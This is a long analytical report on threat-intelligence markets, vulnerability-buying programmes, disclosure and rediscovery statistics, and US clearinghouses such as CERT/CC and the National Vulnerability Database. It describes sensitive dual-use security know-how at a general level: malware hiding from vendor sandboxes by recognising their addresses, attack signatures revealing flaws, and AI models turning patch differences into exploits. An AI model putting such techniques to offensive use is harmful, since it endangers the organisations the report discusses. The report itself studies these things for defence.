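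This estimate assumes that both vendors are looking for the same set of threats. If one mainly protects European banks and the other Asian ministries, each could detect nearly every threat to its own clients, and their feeds would still barely overlap. The true total would then be far below 26,000, and each vendor's coverage would be far better than estimated.

Some evidence suggests that feeds specialise. Both Facebook feeds that Li and colleagues timed had much of their data before it appeared in the telescope or in VirusTotal, a service that checks files and domains with dozens of antivirus scanners. The researchers suggested that attackers were aiming many of these threats at Facebook and its partners. Vendors with different customers will also see different attacks.

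The comparison of 22 groups partly answers this objection, because both vendors claimed to track the same attackers. But one group can use different servers against different victims, and changing one byte of a malicious file changes its fingerprint, so two vendors could both understand a group well yet have few indicators in common. A subscriber who relies on those indicators to raise an alarm would still be exposed to most of the group's known servers and files.

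One of the buyers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed had run a more direct test. An advanced attacker had targeted his bank, so the bank asked four vendors separately what they knew about it and compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor knew nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the test a few times and chose the two vendors that had been right. Li and colleagues proposed a similar test, in which a company records all traffic on its network, identifies the attacks and checks which ones a feed contained. This would give ground truth, but only for that company.

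*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined whole attacks instead of individual indicators. It covered 54 confirmed attacks on services such as energy and health care between 2010 and 2024. Security vendors' free public reports contained something linked to 42 of them (77.8%), and adding US government alerts raised the share to 92.6%. The researchers did not buy any paid feeds, and for overlap between vendors they cited the 2020 study's range of 2.5% to 4.0%.

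These percentages look much better than that range, but they measure something far easier to achieve. A report counted if it named the attacker or the malware, even if it contained none of the addresses used in the attack. Emeksiz and colleagues also excluded any attack unless at least one public source had published something relevant by the day it happened, and they counted signals published after the attack towards coverage. The study therefore can't show how often free reports would have warned a defender in time, but it does show that vendors can publish something about most of a set of well-documented attacks even when their feeds share few indicators.

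Free sources also differ in speed. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. The system found 1,126 indicators and vulnerabilities that also appeared in six public feeds, and it found 18.7% of them before the feeds listed them.

### What buyers pay for

Vendors rarely publish their prices. Bouwman and colleagues gathered 38 prices from public price lists and quotes, all from early 2020 or before. Vendors that sold their own original intelligence charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Services that mainly combined other people's feeds charged $30,000 to $100,000. The two paid services that Li and colleagues studied cost $1,000 to $10,000.

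Customers can bargain, and one negotiated a price down to a tenth of what the seller first asked. An analyst at a large bank called pricing "arbitrary" and said it usually depended on the customer's size, as in the example of the ten deployers. Even the lower prices exclude most small organisations. The head of a bank's intelligence team said that two or three feeds at €115,000 to €135,000 each were "not so bad for a bank", where the whole intelligence team cost up to €1.5 million a year.

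More recent figures come mostly from vendors. In Recorded Future's *2025 State of Threat Intelligence* (2025), 76% of enterprises reported spending at least $250,000 a year on threat intelligence. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and benefits if this level of spending seems normal. The figure covers all spending on threat intelligence, so it does not show whether subscriptions have become more expensive since 2020.

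Some of the organisations that vendors write about probably cannot afford their services. Civil society, which includes charities and other non-governmental organisations, was the third most common subject of the two vendors' reports, after government and finance. Vendors give away a small fraction of their reports, but without the indicators that paying customers receive. A charity might therefore read about a campaign against similar organisations and have no indicators to load into its monitoring tools.

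Paid reports also use information from free sources. Bouwman and colleagues found that vendors' reports often drew on independent researchers' published work, and sometimes included screenshots of the tweets that first described an attack. The vendors explained the context and what a defender could do in much more detail.

That context was a large part of what customers wanted. Between August and December 2019, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan, whose organisations all bought threat intelligence. All 14 valued help in understanding and explaining what they saw. In a typical case, an alert at two in the morning turned out to be a false alarm, and the team had to explain it to a client. Many could also ask the vendor's analysts questions, usually up to about ten a year, and one customer had half of an analyst's working time reserved.

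Customers also wanted to save their analysts' time. Eleven of the 14 valued intelligence clean enough to feed into automatic tools, while only three mentioned price. The head of a security team at an internet provider said one paid source had "a negative value" because its false alarms took so long to investigate. Customers therefore preferred small, carefully selected feeds. A smaller feed will probably miss more attacks, but this worried them much less. One reason may be that analysts have to deal with each false alarm, while a missed attack can go unnoticed for months.

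The head of an oil and gas company's intelligence team said that the team often heard news through free exchanges with other companies in its sector before its paid providers had it. An analyst at a bank said that a colleague elsewhere might send only a few indicators or a short note, whereas a vendor supplied a polished account. The interviewees were a small group who had already chosen to pay, so their views may not be typical of organisations that rely on free sources.

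### Lemons and silver bullets

Only 6 of the 14 interviewees had defined criteria for judging a source. Others relied on what one manager called "a feeling of the analysts". Bouwman and colleagues compared this with two economic accounts of markets where quality is hard to see.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof wrote about the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers lower their offers further. In threat intelligence, a vendor that spent heavily on finding more attacks might be unable to charge more than a careless competitor, because customers could not tell the difference.

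In the second account, the "market for silver bullets", Grigg argued that sellers of security may not know how good their products are either. A vendor knows what it has collected, but not which attacks it missed or how much safer its customers have become. Because nobody can judge quality, buyers copy one another and start to treat a high price or a famous name as evidence of it. Choosing a market leader also protects the person who chose it if something goes wrong.

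The silver-bullets account fits the interviews better. A market for lemons would eventually make buyers less willing to pay, but these buyers were paying large sums and hardly mentioned the cost. Bouwman and colleagues could not test either account because they had no independent measure of quality. Both accounts also apply better to indicators than to reports, because customers cannot easily tell how many of an attacker's servers are missing from a feed, whereas an analyst can usually tell whether a report helped to explain an alert.

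### A free list built by volunteers

Bouwman and colleagues suggested that vendors could improve coverage by sharing indicators with one another. They pointed to the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. In the late 2000s, each company that tracked these sites believed it was protecting its clients well, but missed many sites that its rivals had already found.

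In 2020 thousands of people tried pooling threat data on a much larger scale through the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Joshua Saxe, who worked at the security company Sophos, founded it that March to catch criminals exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join the group or download its list of malicious domains. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) followed the group and compared its list with existing defences.

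More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months, but very few contributed. Of the 738 members who could submit indicators on the group's main platform, 47 did, and 10 members made 90% of the contributions. Bouwman and colleagues suspected that open membership made free-riding worse, because some members may have feared that other firms would use their information commercially. Security companies, including Microsoft and Symantec, also gave the coalition data, and industry sources supplied most of the list. Only 1.2% of the listed domains came from members' submissions on the platform.

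Volunteers at first checked submissions by hand, but the coalition soon switched to VirusTotal, which ran each domain past 84 scanners. The coalition listed a domain automatically if at least 10 scanners flagged it, had a volunteer review it if 4 to 9 did, and dropped it if fewer did. Only 23 of the 84 scanners recognised more than 5% of the listed domains, so a threshold of 10 meant that nearly half of the useful scanners already had to detect a threat before the coalition would publish it automatically.

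This kept false alarms low, but only about 5% of the domains members submitted on the platform reached the list. The list also drifted away from its subject. Only 2.6% of the 46,832 domains it had included by July 2020 contained a word related to the pandemic, slightly fewer than contained "whatsapp".

Even so, the list was useful. Bouwman and colleagues checked whether the companies that manage domain names had disabled each domain, or Google Safe Browsing, which warns users of the major web browsers, had flagged it, before the coalition listed it. This had happened for 58.4% of all listed domains but only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones. The coalition therefore listed about 920 pandemic-related domains, and about 19,500 domains overall, before either defence acted, if either ever did.

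The figure of 25.1% makes the list look somewhat more original than it was, because it leaves out antivirus scanners. Nearly every domain on the list had at least four detections on VirusTotal, so parts of the security industry already knew about it. Some pandemic scams, such as shops selling dubious protective equipment, may also have fallen outside what Google tries to block. When the researchers visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours of listing, 71% were already unavailable.

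The clearest benefit came when Quad9 adopted the coalition's list in May 2020. Quad9 is a free service that translates domain names into internet addresses and refuses to do so for malicious ones. Before then, the share of listed domains it blocked had fallen as low as 30%. Afterwards it blocked almost all of them. Its users got this protection without joining the coalition or buying a feed.

By July members were posting only a few messages a day in the public channels, and the list stopped changing in December. A tool that let members check one another's submissions became available in June, after most of the volunteers had stopped taking part.

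### What vendors pass to one another

Overlap between two vendors' indicators cannot show whether one vendor got an indicator from the other or both found it independently. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* by creating their own indicators. They wrote harmless programs that looked suspicious, partly because the programs imitated software that records keystrokes, and submitted them to 30 security vendors.

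A vendor normally runs a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to see what it does. Each time a program from the study by Galloway and colleagues ran, it contacted a domain name that was unique to that run and contained a coded description of the machine. The researchers controlled the domains, so they could see when another organisation later looked up the same name or ran a copy of the program, and could trace either back to the vendor that first received the program.

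Of the 30 vendors, 67% analysed the programs, but only 17% (about five) shared what they extracted. Four central vendors collected and redistributed much of the information, and most of the others used it without passing it on. Vendors usually extracted the indicators within seconds, but sharing them often took hours or days. Because of these delays, others took up to 20% longer to block or suspend a domain.

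This is better evidence about sharing than overlap is, because the researchers knew where every indicator had started. It may still understate sharing, since a company that received a domain name and stored it without looking it up would have left no trace. The programs also imitated ordinary malware, and vendors may be more protective of what they know about a spy agency's hackers, which is closer to what customers of the most expensive feeds pay for. The delays of hours or days do not mean that the market has become faster since 2018, when the average gap between two vendors was more than a month. The 2018 figure measured the time between an indicator's appearances in two feeds, with no sign that either vendor had passed it to the other.

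Attackers also study these channels. Over 90 days in early 2025, Galloway and colleagues found more than 800 programs on VirusTotal that contained internet or web addresses specific to vendors' sandboxes. A malicious program can use these addresses to detect when a vendor is examining it and hide its malicious behaviour. When the researchers gave their own programs this ability, the number of vendors that received the extracted information fell by 25%, although the programs rarely evaded the four central vendors.

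## Statistical studies of disclosure and of programmes that buy vulnerabilities

Kannan and Telang predicted that a company which buys vulnerabilities would do harm if it leaked them, but they had no data on what happened to the flaws such companies bought. Later researchers used records of patches and attacks to study whether publicity leads software makers to patch flaws faster, what attackers do with purchased flaws, and how often a second person finds a flaw that someone is keeping secret. Most of their data date from 2001 to 2016.

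### How a company buys a vulnerability

iDefense began paying for vulnerabilities in 2002. TippingPoint, which made network security devices, set up a similar programme, the Zero Day Initiative, in 2005. A researcher who has found a flaw, perhaps in a mail server, sends the buyer a full description. The buyer's analysts reproduce the flaw and make an offer. By then the researcher has handed over the goods, which is the difficulty that Arrow described, and has to rely on the buyer's reputation. A researcher who accepts the money promises to keep quiet.

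The buyer then tells the maker of the mail server, free of charge, and waits for a patch. The Zero Day Initiative normally waits 120 days before it publishes some details even without a patch. Meanwhile, the buyer's customers get protection that nobody else has. iDefense sent its subscribers a confidential warning. TippingPoint sent its customers' devices a signature, a pattern that matches the network traffic of an attack, so the devices could block attempts without anyone reading about the flaw. Once the maker releases its patch, the buyer publishes an advisory and its customers lose their head start.

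An exploit broker also buys flaws, usually with working attack code (an exploit), but resells them to clients who want to break into systems. The broker does not tell the software's maker, because a patch would make the flaw useless to those clients. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* lists the offensive uses of a vulnerability, including state-sponsored attacks, surveillance of civilians, police operations and ordinary crime. According to HackerOne, fewer independent researchers reported flaws without pay as the chances to sell them grew. HackerOne runs reward programmes for software makers, so it benefits if people believe this.

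Brokers can often afford to pay more for a flaw than defensive buyers can, because a broker's client may be able to use it for years, while a defensive buyer's customers have a head start of a few months. Outsiders cannot count brokers' sales, so the studies of purchased flaws cover only buyers that report them to the maker and provide no evidence about brokers.

### Whether publicity brings patches sooner

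A software maker that learns of a flaw privately may be slow to fix it, since its customers bear most of the damage from an attack. Publishing the flaw puts pressure on the maker but also informs attackers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to measure the effect of this pressure. They estimated that disclosure makes a maker 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate publication brings the patch forward by almost 29 days.

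Whether those 29 days help users depends on what attackers already know. Suppose a maker would take 60 days to fix a flaw reported to it privately. If the flaw is published instead, the maker releases the patch on about day 31, but until then every attacker can read about a flaw that has no patch. Publication shortens users' exposure by 29 days if attackers were already using the flaw, but creates 31 days of danger if no attacker knew of it.

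Finders have reasons for choosing public or private disclosure that could bias the comparison in either direction. Some may publish in frustration after waiting months for a reply, which would make public disclosure appear to slow patching. It would appear to speed patching up if finders felt free to publish because they knew a patch was nearly ready.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-analyses software data, plotted the 2001 to 2003 data that Arora and colleagues had released. The unadjusted comparison went against the popular belief that publicity makes software makers patch faster. But Arora and colleagues also found that makers patch severe flaws faster. If finders tended to report severe flaws privately, private reports would seem to get quicker fixes even if publicity helped. The estimate of 29 days therefore depends on how well the model adjusts for such differences.

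Arora and colleagues found that open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code, and that software makers responded faster to flaws that the CERT Coordination Center had handled. They suggested that the center had better lines of communication with makers and gave them useful analysis. A company that buys flaws would have to build similar contacts before its private reports got the same attention.

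### What attackers did with purchased flaws

The best test of Kannan and Telang's worry about leaks uses data on attacks against real organisations. Ransbotham's *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008) uses a summary of more than 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, supplied by SecureWorks, a company that monitors its clients' networks. A detection device raises an alert when traffic matches an attack signature, whether or not the attack works. Ransbotham compared flaws first reported through iDefense or the Zero Day Initiative with flaws reported through channels that did not pay finders, such as the CERT Coordination Center and the Bugtraq mailing list.

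The two buyers were the first to report 345 (2.6%) of the 13,249 vulnerabilities that the National Vulnerability Database published in those years. Ransbotham could match 1,252 vulnerabilities to signatures and full records, and attackers exploited 153 of these. He then estimated how quickly attackers exploited purchased flaws compared with the rest, allowing for differences such as how hard each flaw was to exploit and whether a patch existed.

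| Period after publication | Flaws that attackers exploited | Rate for purchased flaws, where 1 means the same as for others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 39 | 0.27 | 0.06 to 1.2 |
| First month | 74 | 0.45 | 0.18 to 1.2 |
| Whole study | 153 | 0.73 | 0.41 to 1.3 |

The ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Ransbotham reported. All of them include 1, so none of the results is significant at the usual 5% level, although those for the first week and first month are significant at the 10% level. A rate of 0.27 would mean that attackers reached purchased flaws in the first week about a quarter as often as other flaws. But with only 39 early cases, one or two more attacks on purchased flaws could have changed that figure substantially.

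The result for attack volume is firmer. Ransbotham counted daily alerts for 343 flaws across 960 client locations. His estimate works out to about 28% fewer alerts a day for purchased flaws, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 44%.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008), a conference paper on two years of alerts, reported that buying vulnerabilities did not make exploitation less likely, but delayed it and reduced the number of alerts. The 2012 journal version also reported a lower risk of exploitation. Because that finding changed between versions, it deserves less weight than the drop in alerts, which appears in every version.

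Purchased flaws also differ in kind from other flaws. About half of all the vulnerabilities in Ransbotham's two years of data came from software that failed to check its input properly, and these were much less likely than others to have gone through a buyer. Flaws that an attacker could exploit from anywhere on the network were also less likely to have gone through a buyer, with odds less than half those of flaws that required access to the machine itself. Criminals who scan the whole internet need flaws they can exploit remotely, so attackers might have been slower to use many purchased flaws no matter who had reported them. Ransbotham adjusts for this in his estimate of alert volume but lists no such adjustment for his published estimates of timing.

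SecureWorks clients were a useful sample because, unless they also bought from iDefense or TippingPoint, they had no early warning of purchased flaws. If the buyers had been leaking, as Kannan and Telang feared, these outsiders should have faced more attacks through purchased flaws than through other flaws, but they faced fewer. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Ransbotham found that 98% of attacks in a year of alerts were not aimed at a particular target, so attempts on SecureWorks clients are probably a fair guide to attempts on everybody else. Presumably fewer attempts succeeded against these clients than elsewhere, though, because they paid someone to watch their networks.

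A leak during the embargo would be much harder to see in these data. The study's estimates of speed start from the day of publication, and detection devices mostly recognise attacks that already have a signature. If an attacker learned of a flaw from a careless subscriber, used it quietly against a few victims and stopped before the advisory came out, the attacks would probably not appear in the data. The study is therefore good evidence that buying vulnerabilities did not lead to a rush of mass attacks after publication, but it provides only weak evidence about what careful attackers did before then.

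### How a signature can give a flaw away

The signatures that subscribers receive for protection can reveal the flaw, because a signature has to describe an attack precisely enough for a machine to recognise it. Suppose a mail server crashes when the sender's name is longer than 512 characters. A signature that blocks such messages shows anyone who can read it which program is at fault, which part of the message to change and how long to make it. An attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the machine, but can skip most of the search for the flaw.

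Anyone who buys or steals a device containing the signature can try to extract it. A seller can encrypt its signatures, but the device must be able to decrypt them to use them. The seller could also make the signature vaguer, so that it blocks every unusually long name, but this would cause more false alarms.

Ransbotham's figures give this concern some support. In the first week, attackers exploited flaws that had a signature on the day of publication at 5.7 times the rate of other flaws. Over the whole study, they did so at 2.4 times the rate. He took this as some evidence that attackers learn from signatures. But a device without a signature cannot raise an alert, so early attacks were easier to see when a signature already existed. Defenders also write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use. Either effect could produce a large difference even if no attacker read a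 signature.

Giving early protection to another customer also gives attackers another place to steal the signature from, which is the same trade-off as in the example of the ten deployers.

### When everyone hears at once

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. Immediate publication, which tells everybody on the same day instead of giving some people early access, led to earlier attacks, a higher risk that attackers would use the flaw at all, and attacks on more firms.

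However, the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham explain in an article for LSE Business Review that attacks on flaws that finders published immediately also ended sooner. They infer that defenders reacted faster too, and that attackers gave up once the attacks stopped working. They therefore decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Again, finders chose which flaws to publish immediately, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

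A similar number of attacks in a shorter time is worse for organisations that are slow to patch. A bank with staff on call might install a fix on the first day, while a school with one part-time technician might take a month. With immediate publication, more of the attacks come while the school is still exposed. Mitra and Ransbotham warned that weaker or poorer groups may be harmed more by decisions about disclosure, and that publishing when defenders are already overburdened may help attackers more than usual.

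Neither study of alerts compares subscribers with non-subscribers, so neither can measure the value of a subscriber's head start. They also cannot separate the effect of paying finders from the effect of restricting who hears first. Ransbotham thought the restrictions might matter more, and noted that the rewards might go to people who would have looked for flaws and reported them anyway. If he is right about the restrictions, a public body that kept a secret as well as iDefense did could get much of the same benefit and give the early protection to hospitals and schools instead of to whoever paid.

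### How often two people find the same flaw

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* starts from the basic argument for looking for flaws, which is that it is better for defenders to find and fix a flaw than for attackers to find and exploit it. The strength of that argument depends on rediscovery, or how often a second person independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. If this hardly ever happens, a secret flaw is nearly harmless unless its holder uses it or loses control of it, and a long embargo adds little risk for outsiders. Each extra week of secrecy gives attackers a real chance to find the flaw too if rediscovery is common.

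Measuring rediscovery is hard because a researcher needs a list of flaws that are still secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained a list of about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the maker does not yet know about, and the exploits written for them. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the list covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a source that RAND did not name, and more than half of the flaws were still secret when the study appeared.

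Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the flaws that other people had independently found and disclosed after different periods. CyberScoop reported that the share was 0.87% after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. A flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public. At these rates, outsiders would disclose about 9 of 1,000 such flaws during a 90-day embargo and about 57 within a year.

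Ablon stressed that the study could count a rediscovery, or "collision", only if the second finder disclosed the flaw. A spy agency that found it and kept quiet would not count. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry most about those agencies. It also called the dataset small and possibly unusual. The people who found these flaws and built exploits for them intended to keep them, and may well have preferred flaws that others were unlikely to notice. An ordinary flaw that someone reports to iDefense could be much easier to find.

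Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, also writing in 2017, studied more than 4,300 flaws in popular products such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They counted cases in which two people reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year, about three times RAND's rate. Many people, both beginners and experts, look for flaws in popular browsers and report them, often for a reward. The two results are compatible if rediscovery depends mostly on how many people are looking and how well hidden the flaw is.

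Even the lower rate leaves out theft, which can expose a flaw without anyone else finding it independently. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's exploit, EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry malware used the exploit to spread through unpatched machines, including many in British hospitals.

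At these rates, paid early access seems to do fairly little harm to people outside the programme, provided the programme tells the maker promptly. The subscribers' head start lasts a few months and ends with a patch for everyone. On RAND's figures, the chance that somebody else publishes the flaw in the first 90 days is about 1%, and Ransbotham found no surge of attacks on purchased flaws afterwards. Outsiders are much worse off with a broker, which gives them no date on which the danger ends. They would also be worse off if the rate of rediscovery had risen a good deal since 2016.

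### What AI does to the case for long embargoes

These studies cover flaws that people found without the AI models that now search software for vulnerabilities. Human experts have different habits and look in different places, which helps keep rediscovery rare. People who run the same few models on the same code are more likely to find the same flaws, and running a model takes much less skill than searching by hand. Rediscovery has therefore probably become more common, especially in open-source software, whose code anyone can give to a model. The size of any increase cannot be inferred from the older rates and would have to be measured.

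How long embargoes should last depends partly on how much AI increases rediscovery. At RAND's rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent about 6 rediscoveries per 1,000 flaws, if they were spread evenly over the period. That benefit would not justify publishing even a few dozen flaws before the makers have a patch. If AI made rediscovery ten times as common, the same cut would prevent about 58, which could easily justify the shorter deadline. Makers that use AI to write and test patches may also be able to meet a shorter deadline without leaving users exposed.

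Attackers had also become faster at exploiting flaws after publication. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimated that the average time from the release of a patch to the exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI probably explains little of this fall, because it began so early. The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so it does not measure how long a typical flaw goes unexploited.

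AI models could reduce the time further by comparing a program before and after its patch. The changed lines show where the flaw was, and working back from them to an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. Subscribers would therefore pay more for a signature that is already running on the day of publication. The school with the part-time technician would be worse off, because attackers may have a working exploit weeks before it installs the patch. The school would need to receive the signature early too, or have software that installs its own patches, because a shorter embargo would not solve this problem.

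## The record of government clearinghouses

Ransbotham suspected that programmes that buy vulnerabilities worked mainly by limiting who heard of a flaw first. If so, a public body could do the same and give the early protection to hospitals and schools. Several US services do parts of that job. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handles flaws that are still secret, and the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database describe flaws once they are public. Automated Indicator Sharing distributes traces of attacks, and Gold Eagle sorts vulnerabilities that people have found with AI. Inspectors general, who audit US government departments from within, have studied the database and the indicator service in detail. Evidence on CERT/CC and Gold Eagle comes mostly from people who work in the field.

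### How CERT/CC passes on a secret flaw

CERT/CC opened in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. It is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation. Since 2020 its staff have used the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where people who find a flaw can discuss it privately with software makers and CERT/CC.

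Someone who finds a flaw fills in a CERT/CC form that asks which product has it and how to reproduce it, and she may ask the staff to withhold her name. The staff usually want to know whether she has already contacted the maker. They save most of their time for cases where the maker doesn't answer, several makers share the flaw, or an attack could endanger the public. If they take the case, they open a private page and invite every maker they think may be affected. The makers all read the same report, and each states whether its products have the flaw. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, even if some makers have no patch by then, while the Zero Day Initiative waits 120 days.

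A single researcher would struggle to do this for a flaw in thirty companies' products, and makers may take a message from CERT/CC more seriously than one from a stranger. Arora and colleagues found that makers responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. But their data and the stories of leaks from CERT/CC that Gal-Or and Ghose recounted date from the early 2000s, when CERT/CC received far fewer reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 that CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts to handle the reports that Gold Eagle would bring. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for a first reading. Makers can't start on a patch during that wait if the finder is relying on CERT/CC to contact them.

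### The database that fell behind

A flaw that becomes public normally gets a number on the CVE list, which CISA funds and the non-profit MITRE runs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies each record into the National Vulnerability Database within about an hour. Contractors then enrich the record by scoring the flaw's severity, classifying the mistake that caused it, collecting references, and adding a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. A hospital's scanning tool can compare the product list with the software on the hospital's computers. If nobody has written the list, a tool that relies on it will miss the flaw.

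Enrichment nearly stopped in February 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traced this to problems with a contract and a budget. NIST had hired its contractor under rules that reserved the work for small businesses, and in January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement. They didn't have one until May 2024, and the new analysts didn't finish training until November.

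Funding ran short at the same time. CISA had contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the database's funding, and did not renew that support in 2024. The official who oversaw the database was unwilling to ask for more, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders moved money to the new contract only after enrichment had nearly stopped for more than a month.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, with more arriving daily, so the auditors calculated that analysts would have had to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline. The analysts have never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000, having grown by an average of about 740 records a month over those 19 months, so analysts were processing most new records but still falling behind.

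A backlog does less damage if the clearinghouse handles the dangerous flaws first. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, which federal agencies generally had two weeks to fix. The auditors thought NIST should enrich each of these within one weekday. Of the 226 they checked, 34% took longer. A defender could still see from CISA's catalogue that attackers were using the flaw, but might have had to work out by hand which machines had it.

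CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024 and invited NIST to announce it jointly, but NIST did not take part. NIST's system could not show who had supplied each piece of data, so NIST declined to use CISA's work until March 2025 in case readers mistook it for NIST's own. The two agencies employed the same contractor and duplicated each other's work on individual flaws at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000. CISA stopped listing affected products in December 2024, partly because the lists took so long to write, and NIST is now the only federal source of them.

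The auditors' most debatable advice was that NIST should stop recalculating severity scores, since most records now arrive with a score from somebody else, and put about $800,000 over two years to better use. Three of the auditors' specialists had scored a sample of flaws, with two people scoring each one, and the pairs chose identical score components for only 8 of 69. The auditors concluded that scores depend on who does the scoring. But disagreement among scorers could also be a reason to have one trained team score everything. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check every score, and that the people who submit flaws may be biased. A software maker does have a motive to call its own flaw minor, though the auditors noted that NIST offered no evidence of biased scores.

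NIST accepted all six recommendations but disputed much of the reasoning. Its lawyers argued that several laws require it to do this work, that CISA had duplicated NIST's mandate rather than the other way around, and that the auditors had ignored a surge of new records caused by AI. AI helps explain why the backlog persists, but it cannot explain how the backlog began, because NIST had known about the contractor problem since 2022.

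In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw, and it now analyses only those that meet its risk criteria. In August it asked the public how to rebuild the National Vulnerability Database. According to MeriTalk, the request for information covered seven areas, from using AI to manage vulnerabilities to data standards. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the questions included whether the current numbering, product names and severity scores are still good enough, and that answers were due by 13 October. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* proposed four structural changes that would rebuild the whole CVE system, not only NIST's part of it.

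On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice president warned the CVE programme's board that the contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. A lapse would have been worse than NIST's slowdown, because both paid and free products use CVE numbers to refer to flaws. Without new numbers, a hospital with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether they were reporting one flaw or two. In May 2026 the Commerce auditors still described CISA as the list's sponsor and MITRE as its operator, so the list continues to depend on one agency's budget.

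Nobody has measured how many break-ins the slowdown caused. The auditors counted records, delays and dollars, and inferred from these that missing enrichment makes serious flaws more likely to stay open. That is plausible, but for a well-staffed bank the only effect may have been that an analyst spent an afternoon reading the software maker's own advisory.

### What companies did when the free data stopped

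Companies that sell vulnerability data stood to gain from NIST's trouble. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General observed that when enrichment stops, users have to analyse flaws themselves or turn to other sources, such as commercial products. Its auditors surveyed people who had signed an open letter of complaint about the database in April 2024, and 75% of respondents said they had come to rely on it less. The share among ordinary users is probably lower, since the respondents had already complained in public. Even among these respondents, 80% agreed that the database offers data they can't get elsewhere.

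Some companies gave part of their product away. In March 2024, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, launched NVD++, a free and more dependable copy of the government's records that listed the affected products for many entries NIST had not processed. Anchore, which sells tools for checking software, published its own corrections for anyone to use. Both companies could expect some free users to become customers, and Anchore also needed the missing data for its own tools.

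The open letter is further evidence of this. More than 50 security professionals urged Congress and the Commerce Secretary to investigate the database's decline, and the first name on the letter is Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard. Companies like his would have had little reason to ask the government to rescue the free database if they had only been competing with it. Many commercial tools are built on its records. NIST counted about 300,000 users in the 30 days before 7 April 2026, who downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day, which suggests that much of the traffic came from machines.

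Software makers also helped fill in the records. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit records to the CVE list were including severity scores. They had less success listing affected products. Even large companies could not get NIST's format right, so analysts had to redo their entries, and outsiders could propose new product names only by email. NIST is now building a way for makers to submit names directly.

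Companies competed with the public record, depended on it and repaired parts of it, sometimes all at once, but they did not replace it. A company can withdraw a free service when its plans change, and an organisation can use the service only if someone on its staff knows it exists. The bank could pay to get around the gap in 2024, as Kannan and Telang's model would predict of a user with a lot to lose. A school using a free scanner that read only the government's records probably did not know that anything was missing.

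### Twelve million indicators, then fewer than one million

CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 as a free service through which machines exchange indicators of attacks. An organisation that detects an attack sends in the attacker's address, and other participants' systems receive it within moments. Participants also exchange defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a certain kind of traffic. Companies, federal agencies, ISACs and foreign governments can take part.

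The service has been unstable, according to yearly figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
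| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
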